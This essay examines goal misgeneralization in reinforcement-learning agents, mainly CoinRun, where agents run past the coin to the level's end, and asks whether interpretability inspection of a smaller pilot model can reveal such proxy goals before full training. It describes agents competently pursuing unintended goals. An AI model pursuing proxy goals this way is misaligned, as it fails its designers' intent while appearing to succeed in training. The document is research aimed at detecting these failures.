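# Inspecting pilot agents to find proxy features before full training

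## Proxy goals and the case for a pilot run

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more of it. Sometimes the agent learns to pursue something that accompanied reward throughout training instead of the goal its designers intended. This is called a proxy goal. An agent with a proxy goal collects as much reward in training as one with the intended goal, so the designers cannot tell from the reward which goal the agent has. The property of the situation that the agent relies on, such as a wall that always stands beside the reward, is called a proxy feature.

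One proposal for dealing with proxy goals is to first train a cheaper pilot model, with fewer parameters or training steps than the planned run, and inspect its internals for proxy features. Researchers would then change the training environment so that those features no longer correlate with reward before paying for the full run. Most of the relevant evidence comes from models that were not trained as pilots, and much of it comes from one video game.

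### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents cope with levels they have not met before. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right, behind obstacles and enemies that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and the level ends when the character collects it, dies, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

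The agent's policy chooses an action, such as jumping to the right, based on the picture on the screen. Its value function estimates how much reward is still to come, so the estimate should be high when the character is about to reach the coin and low when the character is about to be hit by a saw. In the CoinRun agents discussed below, both parts use the output of one shared neural network. The value function's estimates guide changes to the policy during training, but the agent doesn't use them directly to choose actions.

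CoinRun uses procedural generation, the automatic creation of varied content by an algorithm, to keep agents from memorizing levels. A program builds each level from a number called a seed. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did markedly better on those levels than on new ones, and some of the gap remained even with 16,000 training levels.

CoinRun later became one of the 16 games in the Procgen suite, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built for the same purpose and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They list what the generator controls in CoinRun: the number and types of platform sections, the location of the crates, and the location and types of the obstacles. The list does not include the coin's position. As a baseline, they also trained a policy that could not see the screen. In CoinRun it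 earned 5 out of a possible 10 points, presumably by heading right and jumping a lot.

### The goal misgeneralization experiments

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) set out to show that proxy goals arise in practice. In a revised version published in 2022, they called the phenomenon goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training (out-of-distribution situations). These agents kept their skills in new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal, which differs from an ordinary failure to generalize, where the agent can no longer act competently.

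For each experiment they adapted a Procgen game. By default, they trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). They then tested it on levels where something held fixed during training had changed. In CoinRun, they trained with the coin in its usual place and tested with it placed at random. The agent still dodged obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Occasionally it collected the coin by running into it.

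Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the result with a different training algorithm, averaging over ten runs. They also tested the agent with the coin made invisible, and it scored almost the same. The agent therefore seems to have earned its points on the altered levels by bumping into the coin on the way past.

The CoinRun agent's value function and policy learned different proxies, so "reach the right-hand end" is too loose a description of what the agent learned. Koch and colleagues ran the value function on 950 images from different stages of a level, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels in which the character could walk through the end wall. A policy aimed at the highest value estimates would have made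 the character stop at the wall or come back to it, but in all 114 cases in which the character reached the wall, it kept going right. The proxy in the value function was therefore "be at the wall", while the one in the policy was "move right". A researcher who examined only the value function would have misunderstood what the agent does.

Two of the other experiments use mazes. In one, the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Koch and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training. When they later put it in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the top right corner. Every maze has a different layout, so getting there still took skill at finding a path.

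In the other maze, the reward was a yellow gem at a random place, so no corner or direction could serve as a proxy. At test, the agent had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It chose the star 89% of the time (n = 102), according to the 2022 version, favouring colour over shape. It is hard to call either choice a mistake, because nothing in training had settled whether the goal was "the yellow thing" or "the gem". However, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape tended to outweigh colour in newer maze agents.

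The last experiment, keys and chests, is in some ways the most instructive because the proxy was an imperfect stand-in for reward even in training. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses one to open each chest, and only opening chests brings reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, and an agent that gathered every key and opened chests along the way did very well. Koch and colleagues then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were now useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory, which was displayed in a corner of the screen.

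Koch and colleagues sort these failures into three kinds:

- **Action proxies.** A simple pattern of movement stands in for the goal, as in CoinRun and the cheese maze. (The 2022 version separates a direction, such as "right", from a location, such as the top right corner.)
- **Ambiguous observations.** Several visible features mark the goal in training and later come apart, as with the yellow gem.
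- **Instrumental goals.** The agent comes to pursue something that is only a means to reward, as with the keys.

They also give conditions under which such failures can occur. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, some proxy must roughly track the reward in training, and the proxy and the reward must later diverge. They note that these conditions are weak, and most realistic tasks will meet the first two. The outcome then depends on whether the learning process favours the proxy. They expect it to when the proxy is simpler than the true reward, when it is easier to predict, or when it appears often while the reward is rare. They argue for these factors, and their experiments illustrate them without testing one against another.

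### What randomization leaves out

An obvious remedy for the CoinRun failure is to move the coin around during training, and placing even a small share of coins at random makes the failure less common. This is an example of domain randomization, which means randomly varying properties of the training environment so that the agent cannot rely on them. A property that the designer can vary, such as the coin's position, is called an environment factor.

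The technique has a good record in robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a vision system only on crude simulated images, and it could then locate real objects on a table to within about 1.5 cm. They varied the number and shape of distracting objects, the position and texture of everything on the table, the camera's position and angle, the lights, and the noise in the image. They drew up this list by hand and left the table's height fixed, with good reason, since this let them estimate positions from a single uncalibrated camera. But it also meant that nothing in training discouraged the system from relying on that height.

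Randomization removes only the proxies that someone thought to vary, and adding more levels of the same sort does not remove the rest. In the Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Koch and colleagues used 100,000 and still got an agent that ignored the coin, because the coin was at the far right in every level.

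Shah and colleagues regard this as a core difficulty with diverse training data. The designer has to anticipate "*all* the relevant kinds of diversity" before deployment, but many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing them. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurant tables before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking them after its user comes to prefer video calls.

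The missing factor may not be obvious. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where it got reward for apples, lost reward when a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present during that time, so a strong preference for shields helped the agent. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it got fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes, so the factor that needed varying was episode length.

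Varying the right factor may not be enough if it varies too rarely. Suppose that the proxy and the intended goal require different behavior in a share *p* of training levels, and that each level is worth 10 points. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly then falls short of the best possible average by at most 10*p* points. If *p* is 1%, that is at most a tenth of a point, so ordinary training puts little pressure on the agent to change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes a formal version of this argument and proposes training the agent to minimize its worst expected shortfall instead of maximizing its average reward. A level where the proxy and the goal differ then counts in full, however rare it is. But the level generator must still be able to produce such a level, which depends on what the designer thought to include.

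Tests of behaviour have the same problem. Koch and colleagues exposed the CoinRun proxy by moving the coin, which required them to suspect beforehand that the coin's position might matter. The best argument for looking inside a model is that an inspection might find a proxy that nobody had suspected and so would not have tested for.

### The pilot proposal as four claims

In CoinRun the pilot procedure would go roughly as follows. Researchers train a small agent on the standard levels and examine it. They notice that it responds to the end wall, or that it favours moving right whatever is on the screen. They then change the generator so that it scatters the coin, and train the large agent on the new levels. For the pilot to have earned its cost, four claims must all hold:

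1. The pilot has adopted a proxy.
2. Inspection reveals that proxy.
3. The full run would adopt the same proxy if the environment stayed as it was.
4. The finding names something that the designer can vary.

Because all four claims are necessary, moderate doubts about each add up to serious doubt about the whole procedure. As an illustration, if each claim had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the procedure would have only about a 41% chance of succeeding (0.8⁴).

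Whether the pilot has a proxy at all depends partly on its competence. An agent that dies at the first saw can't show whether it would have run past the coin. This is the robust skills condition on Koch and colleagues' list, and it sets a minimum on the compute needed to train a pilot.

Researchers have several tools for inspecting a pilot agent, most of which work on a model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Attribution divides a model's output among the inputs or internal activations that contributed to it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that a person can name each direction. Ablation removes or neutralizes an internal component to see what changes. None of these tools is guaranteed to give the right answer, and in CoinRun,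 researchers who looked inside a trained agent took its value function to be responding to the coin.

I think the designer most needs evidence for the claim that the full run would adopt the same proxy as the pilot.

A designer has little reason to assume that a full run will learn the same proxy as its pilot. Shah and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as a case where two settings of a network's parameters both do well on the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Which setting training reaches depends on the biases of the architecture and the learning algorithm, and on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters. Even two runs of the same size could therefore differ. Size may also matter. Koch and colleagues suggest that where the true reward is hard to predict, a larger model may be less prone to goal misgeneralization because it can model that reward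 better. Shah and colleagues list the effect of scale as a question for future work.

A pilot can differ from the full run in two ways, with unequal consequences. If the pilot agent learns a proxy that the full run would have avoided, the designers vary a factor unnecessarily, which is usually a small loss. If the full run produces a proxy that the pilot agent was too small or too briefly trained to learn, the designers pay for the full run under a false sense of security.

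Even a correct finding may not make clear how to change the environment. In CoinRun, the proxy feature is the end wall, but the factor to vary is the coin's position. The keys example is harder still, because an agent that plays the game properly must also notice keys. A component that detects keys is therefore not evidence of a proxy goal. The agent goes wrong by giving too much weight to keys when they are plentiful, and the fix is to vary the ratio of keys to chests.

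### Smaller networks and shorter training

A pilot can use less compute than the full run by having a smaller network or a shorter training run, and the two approaches carry different risks. A smaller network may lack the capacity to learn what the full model will learn. In the Procgen networks, halving the number of channels in each layer (the parallel grids of activations that make up a layer) cuts the number of parameters to about a quarter. But when Cobbe and colleagues compared four networks across the suite, the smallest and most basic one almost completely failed to train.

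A shorter pilot run trains the same network but stops early. Cobbe and colleagues report that a standard run of 200 million steps takes about 24 GPU-hours, and that a run of 25 million steps on the suite's easy setting takes about 3. The easy setting also changes the mix of levels, so a pilot that used it would differ from the full run in its environment as well as its length. Researchers can also study a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through training, to see what a shorter run would have produced.

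An agent's goals may change as training goes on. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent gets reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent first learned to chop indiscriminately and wiped out nearly all the trees. It learned to chop sustainably only after a long period of almost no reward. A pilot that stopped during the indiscriminate chopping would have shown a goal that the agent gave up later in training. In contrast, Brown and Young found that what their agents learned to value in a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal.

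A full CoinRun training run takes only 24 or 30 GPU-hours, so a pilot would hardly be worth the trouble when one could simply train the agent, test it and train it again. A pilot makes economic sense for runs that need far more compute, but the clearest demonstrations of proxy goals come from small runs.

Researchers training a language model can sometimes also inspect a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score outputs and whose scores serve as the reward in training. The reward model exists before that training begins, so they can search it for proxies without training a pilot agent. But any proxy they found there would be a flaw in the reward itself, whereas the CoinRun agent went wrong even though its reward was correct.

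## Attribution and feature visualization on a CoinRun agent

In 2020, a year before Koch and colleagues moved the coin, a team of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, examined a trained CoinRun agent. The agent was not a pilot, since the team had no larger run in mind, and they trained it for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as Koch and colleagues trained theirs. But their position was much like that of someone inspecting a pilot, because they had a competent agent and wanted to know what it had learned, with no particular fault to look for.

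### The agent and its network

The agent receives one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time and has no memory, so the game shows the character's horizontal and vertical speed through the shades of two small squares in the image's top left corner. The network uses the image to compute a probability for each of nine actions and a value estimate. The only reward is a fixed one for getting the coin, so the value estimate amounts to the chance that the agent will finish the level, discounted by 0.1% for each remaining step.

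The image first passes through five convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces one channel. The first layer has 16 channels and the other four have 32 each. Three fully connected layers follow, with 256, 512 and 10 units. The final 10 units output the value estimate and the scores for the nine actions.

The team cut a standard design from 12 convolutional layers to five to make the network easier to interpret. They also removed the connections that let information skip layers. Cutting layers seemed to matter most, because it concentrated object detection in the third convolutional layer instead of spreading it over several. Nearly all of the analysis uses that layer, since the team found the others much harder to interpret. The agent still played well, failing about one level in 200.

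A designer could do the same with a pilot. But if the full run uses the standard 12-layer network, the two runs will differ in architecture as well as in size or length, so there is less reason to expect them to learn the same proxy.

### Dividing up the value estimate

The team wanted to know how much each activation in the third layer contributed to the value estimate. If *x* is the image, *A*(*x*) is the layer's activations, and *F* is the rest of the network up to the value output, then the value estimate is *V*(*x*) = *F*(*A*(*x*)).

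A simple method is to multiply each activation by the slope of *F*, meaning how fast the output changes with that activation. This can give wrong results when the slope varies. Suppose the output equals a single activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If the activation is 2, the slope is zero, so the method assigns it zero attribution even though it accounts for the whole output.

The method the team chose, integrated gradients, avoids this by scaling all the activations up together from zero to their actual values and averaging the slope along the way:

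attribution(*x*) = *A*(*x*) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(*αA*(*x*)) d*α*

Here ∇*F* is the list of slopes, *α* runs from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. In the example above, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct. For the real network, the team approximated the integral by averaging the slopes at *α* = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.

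The attributions sum to *V*(*x*) − *F*(0). To see this, let *g*(*α*) = *F*(*αA*(*x*)), the output when all activations are scaled by *α*. By the chain rule, the derivative of *g* is the sum, over all activations, of each activation times the slope of *F* with respect to it at *αA*(*x*). Integrating this derivative from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral also equals *g*(1) − *g*(0) = *F*(*A*(*x*)) − *F*(0) = *V*(*x*) − *F*(0).

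This guarantee covers only the total. Any other path from zero to the actual activations would give the same total but might divide it differently. The method also doesn't explain *F*(0), the output when every activation in the layer is zero. For the value function, *F*(0) was about as large as the average estimate, which makes it a reasonable baseline. But when the same formula is applied to action scores, the baseline could hide a fixed preference. If an agent preferred moving right whatever was on the screen, that preference would be part of *F*(0) and would not be attributed to any feature. Koch and colleagues found the proxy "move right" in their agent's policy.

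### From attributions to named features

One image yields more than ten thousand attributions, one for each channel at each position in the grid. Most are negligible. In one example, ten of them made up over 80% of the total (ignoring signs).

The team used non-negative matrix factorization to reduce the 32 channels to a handful of features. They took a few thousand images from the agent's play and made a large table of attributions, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. The method approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers. One lists a few directions, each a weighted combination of channels, and the other gives the amount of each direction in each row. Attributions can be negative, as when a nearby buzzsaw lowers the value estimate, so the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

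Most of the resulting directions were close to a single channel, so the procedure in effect picked out the channels that mattered most to the value estimate. The team also tried applying it to activations instead of attributions. When the number of directions was small, attributions usually gave more informative ones, because a channel can respond strongly to something that doesn't affect the output.

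Each direction is a list of 32 numbers. To work out what a direction responds to, the team found the images and positions that activated it most strongly, cut out the image patch at each position, and looked at what the patches had in common. They then labeled the direction by hand. Many labels were simple, such as a coin, a step or the left edge of a box. Others were ambiguous, including one for buzzsaws or platforms and another that the team marked with a question mark.

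A label can also be incomplete. Because the character is always in the center of the image and the speed squares are always in the corner, one channel can respond to different things at different positions. To check for this, the team looked for the image that activated the direction most strongly at each position. The coin direction also responded strongly to the horizontal speed square when its shade meant that the character was moving right at full speed, which someone who had seen only the patches with coins would have missed.

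The team then colored each image according to the attributions of the main directions and played back whole levels with these colors overlaid, which let them explain individual failures. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air, and the agent, having no memory, steered into it. The team also searched for moments when the value estimate was badly wrong. At one point it jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin direction. At another it fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching character looked like a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

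### Why synthesized images failed

The better-known form of feature visualization starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a chosen neuron's activation. This produces recognizable textures and parts of objects in networks trained to classify photographs, but in the CoinRun network it produced featureless clouds of color in every layer except the first. The visualizations therefore used the strongest examples from real play instead.

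The team tried several ways to fix this, but none made a noticeable difference. They shifted the image by larger and smaller amounts between optimization steps, penalized extreme colors, and optimized for combinations of channels instead of single neurons. They also retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork and with noise added to the images.

Their explanation is that CoinRun contains only a few visual patterns, so a network can recognize a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels that occurs nowhere else in the game. This shortcut works on images from the game but behaves unpredictably on others. The adjustment procedure can search all possible images, so it ends up at ones that trigger the shortcut but don't look like anything recognizable.

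If this explanation is right, the clouds were a sign that the network relied on shortcuts, and choosing examples from real play removed that sign. Features that occur together in the game also occur together in examples taken from it. The team acknowledged that a method that stays this close to the training data may fail to separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause, a distinction that is essential for finding proxy features.

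### Testing the labels by editing weights

The team checked two of their labels by making the agent blind to the labeled object. Given a direction *v*, they multiplied the next layer's weights by *I* − *vv*ᵀ/‖*v*‖², where *I* is the identity matrix, so that the layer ignored the component of the activations along *v*. Since the directions were close to single channels, this form of ablation is roughly the same as disconnecting one channel. It affects the agent's behavior as well as its value estimates because the policy and the value function share these layers.

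They tested each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the character. The table gives the percentage of levels failed for each cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
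| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels. Editing the agent to ignore the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw deaths about 34 times as common without changing how often it died from other causes. The second edit also raised deaths from right-moving enemies, which makes sense because enemies turn around.

The last row shows that the buzzsaw edit only partly removed the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised failures by 31.83 percentage points, and the edit raised them by 12.39, so by this measure the edit removed about 39% of that ability. The true share may be a little lower, because a level can contain several buzzsaws and the agent fails if it misses just one. The team repeated the edit on more directions, but could remove about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered.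 They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that their interface had not found.

This limits what an inspection can rule out. If researchers ablate a feature in a pilot and the behavior largely persists, the feature may still have been important, because other features may have compensated for its loss. Finding one feature for the end wall also doesn't mean there are no others. Both edits concerned hazards, and the team reported no such test for the coin direction, which bears most directly on the agent's goal.

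### The diversity hypothesis

The layer the team could read detects objects and their positions, and CoinRun's level generator varies how objects are arranged. The layers on either side were much harder to read. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorized arrangements of color. It also has only a few rules, and the later layers seemed to mix objects in ways the team could not decipher.

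From this match they formed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that features people can understand tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. They based the "only if" on the reasoning that training does not favor general features when a network can memorize the particular cases. They meant the "if" more loosely, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

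They tested the hypothesis by training agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two runs for each number of levels. Two researchers independently rated eight features from each agent without knowing how many levels it had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently responded to the same kind of object and its effect on the value estimate made sense. The percentages of interpretable features below are averages of four ratings (two runs by two raters), with the lowest and highest in brackets.

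| Training levels | Unseen levels completed, run 1 / run 2 | Features interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8% / 64.1% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 67.0% / 67.6% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 74.9% / 73.5% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 89.9% / 90.4% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 97.5% / 97.4% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 98.7% / 98.9% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99.3% / 99.4% | 84% (70–96%) |

Every agent completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so training success did not reveal these differences. For the agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly during play, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps remained in each level. The features it used for this responded to irrelevant background objects.

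The overall trend is large, but the individual ratings are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The team also acknowledged that the raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on from how smooth its value estimates were. Rating was tedious, and the raters stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which biases the result toward the trend they saw. The team called the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

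The experiment also varied only the number of layouts, not the coin's position or anything else that the generator holds fixed.

### Consequences for a pilot

If the trend is real, a pilot agent can be competent and still have features that are hard to interpret. Agents trained on 3,000 levels finished about 90% of new ones, but the raters could interpret only about a third of their features. An agent that good could easily show a proxy goal in its behavior even if inspecting its features revealed little.

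A pilot trained on too few levels can also be useless because it memorizes a route instead of learning the game. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for the Procgen games on a single fixed sequence of levels, with agents moving to the next level only after completing the current one. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the sequence, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Inspecting a pilot trained this way would reveal little about what a full run on varied levels would pursue.

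A short pilot run can still use many levels, because generating them takes little compute compared with training. Each level lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a run of 25 million steps plays at least 25,000 levels if each one is new. In the table, most features were already readable at 10,000 levels. But those agents had trained for far longer than 25 million steps, so the experiment does not show whether a short run on many levels gives equally readable features.

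The harder problem is whatever the environment holds fixed. The coin and the end wall always appear together, so attribution may not divide the credit between them correctly. If the diversity hypothesis is right, the lack of variety that gives an agent its proxy also makes the features involved harder to interpret, so inspection would work worst on the features a designer most needs to find.

Training the pilot on a more varied environment than the one planned for the full run might make its features easier to read, but it would not solve this problem. If the extra variety included the coin's position, the pilot might never learn the proxy.

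### Later evidence

The closest recent work to a test of the hypothesis comes from robotics. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two such models, both fine-tuned on recorded demonstrations, and sorted the resulting features into general and memorized ones. A general feature is active across many scenes, for example whenever the robot grasps something, while a memorized one is tied to a particular scene or recording.

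The share of memorized features fell as the training data became more diverse. It was 99.55% for a model trained on the narrow LIBERO-Goal task set, 97.37% for one trained on the broader LIBERO set, which has 130 tasks, and 89.19% for one trained on DROID, which has 1,545. This agrees with the reasoning behind the hypothesis, but the comparison is loose. The LIBERO-Goal model has a different architecture from the other two, and Swann and colleagues sorted the features with one automatic classifier for both LIBERO sets and another for DROID, each fitted to only 30 hand-labelled examples.

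However, diversity did not make the features easier to interpret. When the researchers judged random samples by hand, they could interpret 34 of 40 features from the LIBERO model, 31 of 40 from the DROID model and 30 of 40 from the LIBERO-Goal model. Differences this small could be due to chance. The researchers also used a more lenient standard than the one used for CoinRun. They counted a feature as interpretable even if it responded to one particular scene, whereas the CoinRun raters marked a feature down if it made the value estimate depend on irrelevant background.

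The more lenient standard may be more useful for finding proxies. A feature tied to one kitchen is a poor general concept, but a designer would want to know that the robot depends on that kitchen. The result therefore weakens the worry that narrow training makes features unreadable, at least for large pretrained models. These models learned by imitation and had already seen a lot of other data, so it is unclear how far this applies to a game agent trained from scratch.

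Recent work on game agents shows how thoroughly they can be dissected, though it does not test the hypothesis directly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. The agent had trained on 900,000 levels for 2 billion steps, as many steps as the CoinRun agent. They inspected all 96 channels that carry information from one step to the next and labelled 75 of them. Of those 75, 59 store the planned paths of the boxes and the player. A strong activation at a square in one of these channels means that whatever is there will move in the channel's direction.

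They tested the labels more thoroughly than the CoinRun team had. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. By editing the channels for box movement, they could make the agent switch to an action they chose 86.3% of the time. They found the same mechanisms in four other agents trained from different random starting points.

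The analysis also found a gap between the reward and what the agent had learned. Every step in Sokoban slightly reduces the reward, so the agent should prefer short paths. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not represent length at all. The network extends possible paths from the boxes and the targets a few squares at a time and selects whichever connects first. That is usually the shortest path, but the researchers used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Because they found the mechanism before they produced the behavior, this is good evidence that inspection can find a proxy, although this one was harmless and finding it required an unusually complete account of the network.

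Another study of Sokoban agents, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), found evidence of planning by using probes, simple models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. It extended the finding to an agent with a different architecture and to a second game, Mini PacMan. Probes are less suited to finding unsuspected proxies, because the researcher has to choose the quantity in advance. They can also be misleading. Taufeeque and colleagues report that earlier probes for their agent relied partly on channels that only correlated with the plan, and that editing the agent through those probes worked less well than editing the path channels.

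Diverse training does not guarantee one readable channel per object, either. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent for the Procgen game Heist, in which the player collects colored keys to reach a gem. The agent used the CoinRun team's five-layer design and trained on an unlimited supply of levels. The same channels responded to every key and to the gem, and the strength of the response indicated which object it was. Sparse autoencoders, which might have separated the objects, showed the same pattern. The pattern became clear only from tracking average activations over whole episodes, and a researcher who looked only at each channel's strongest examples could easily have missed it.

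In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) compared heat maps of where five kinds of CoinRun agent direct their attention. All five trained on the same 10 levels for 1 million steps, so the comparison does not test the effect of level diversity.

None of these studies varied training diversity while holding everything else fixed, and the CoinRun ratings from 2020 remain the most direct evidence for the hypothesis. The studies also leave open whether the CoinRun team's tools could have revealed the agent's proxy in advance. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering neural networks, includes building on the CoinRun techniques to predict that the agent will ignore a moved coin.

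## How the CoinRun agent's proxy escaped inspection

The CoinRun team published their agent's weights, so Koch and colleagues could test that agent on levels with the coin in a random place. Like the agents they had trained, it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Yet the coin had been one of the clearest features in the 2020 analysis, where it raised the agent's value estimate. Anyone who used that analysis to predict what the agent would do with a moved coin would probably have been wrong.

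### Repeating the analysis with moved coins

Koch and colleagues then ran the team's attribution tools on images from the altered levels. The coin generally no longer received any positive attribution. A single direction had seemed to pick out coins on ordinary levels, but on the altered levels several directions had coins among their strongest examples, sometimes mixed with buzzsaws or colored ground. None of these directions seemed to detect coins regardless of the surroundings. Koch and colleagues considered the results inconclusive, since the network was sensitive to the coin in some way that they could not identify.

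They got a clearer result by following the value estimate through one episode on an altered level. The estimate may have risen a little in response to the coin, but it rose far more when the character was about to reach the right-hand wall. One episode is weak evidence, and their later comparison over 950 images is much stronger.

The lead researcher on the 2020 team replied to these results and accepted the main finding, saying there was no doubt that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level and not the coin. His objections concerned the repeated attribution analysis.

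He pointed out that the two groups had used different versions of the game. The published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the two squares that show the character's speed. The agent therefore faced altered levels and missing squares at once. The missing squares could matter for the coin in particular, because the coin direction also responded to the horizontal speed square. The team had also released an agent trained on the Procgen version, which made it possible to check how much the missing squares mattered.

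Koch and colleagues had also used the altered levels to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. The procedure keeps only the few directions that matter most, so the coin direction may still have had some attribution, but too little to be selected. He suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and computing their attributions on the altered ones. If the coin's attribution had really fallen, the earlier layers might be responding less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers might be giving that response less weight. He expected some of both.

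His last warning was that a direction that gives coins only a small weight can still have coins in most of its strongest examples, because those are the extreme cases. The team's own "buzzsaw or platform" direction had this problem. All of its examples contained buzzsaws, but during play it often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

These objections don't change the fact that the agent ignored the coin. Koch and colleagues' own agents, which trained on the Procgen version, also ignored it, so the missing squares cannot be the general explanation. But the objections leave it unclear why the attributions changed.

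In the revised version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tried a simpler form of attribution on their agent, using the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The researchers looked only at the gradients' magnitudes because the signs were hard to interpret. For example, a buzzsaw could appear to raise the value. They concluded that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, but the maps alone could not rule out that the coin mattered too. By then they knew how the agent behaved and were looking for the wall.

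### Two cues that always coincide

The 2020 team had also found attributions with puzzling signs. In one image, the buzzsaw channel had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. Their best guess was collinearity. When two quantities always rise and fall together, you can't tell from the data how much each contributes. One pair they mentioned was coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level.

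They illustrated the problem with a toy example. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the long wall, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Any split of *a*% for the coin and *b*% for the wall fits the training data if *a* + *b* = 2. Every level with both a coin and a long wall gives this same equation, so 100,000 such levels determine the split no better than one does.

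The table shows how different splits would affect the value estimate if the coin and the wall were separated. The last split is an addition to the team's example, and it resembles what Koch and colleagues later found.

| Split | Coin and wall in view | Coin only | Wall only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| *a* = 3, *b* = −1 | +2% | +3% | −1% |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 2 | +2% | 0 | +2% |

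A counterfactual input, in which one thing is changed to see how the output responds, supplies the missing equation. An image with a coin and no wall gives *a* directly, and *b* is then 2 − *a*. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralization became much rarer.

Someone who can look inside the network may still be able to distinguish features that are collinear in the training data. After training, *a* and *b* are fixed numbers, and in a model this simple, integrated gradients would recover them exactly. A real network is harder to inspect because its channels are unlabeled. The team labeled them by looking at images from ordinary play, in which coins always appear near a long wall. If a channel responded to a yellow shape beside a wall, the images that activated it most would contain coins, and the team would probably label it "coin".

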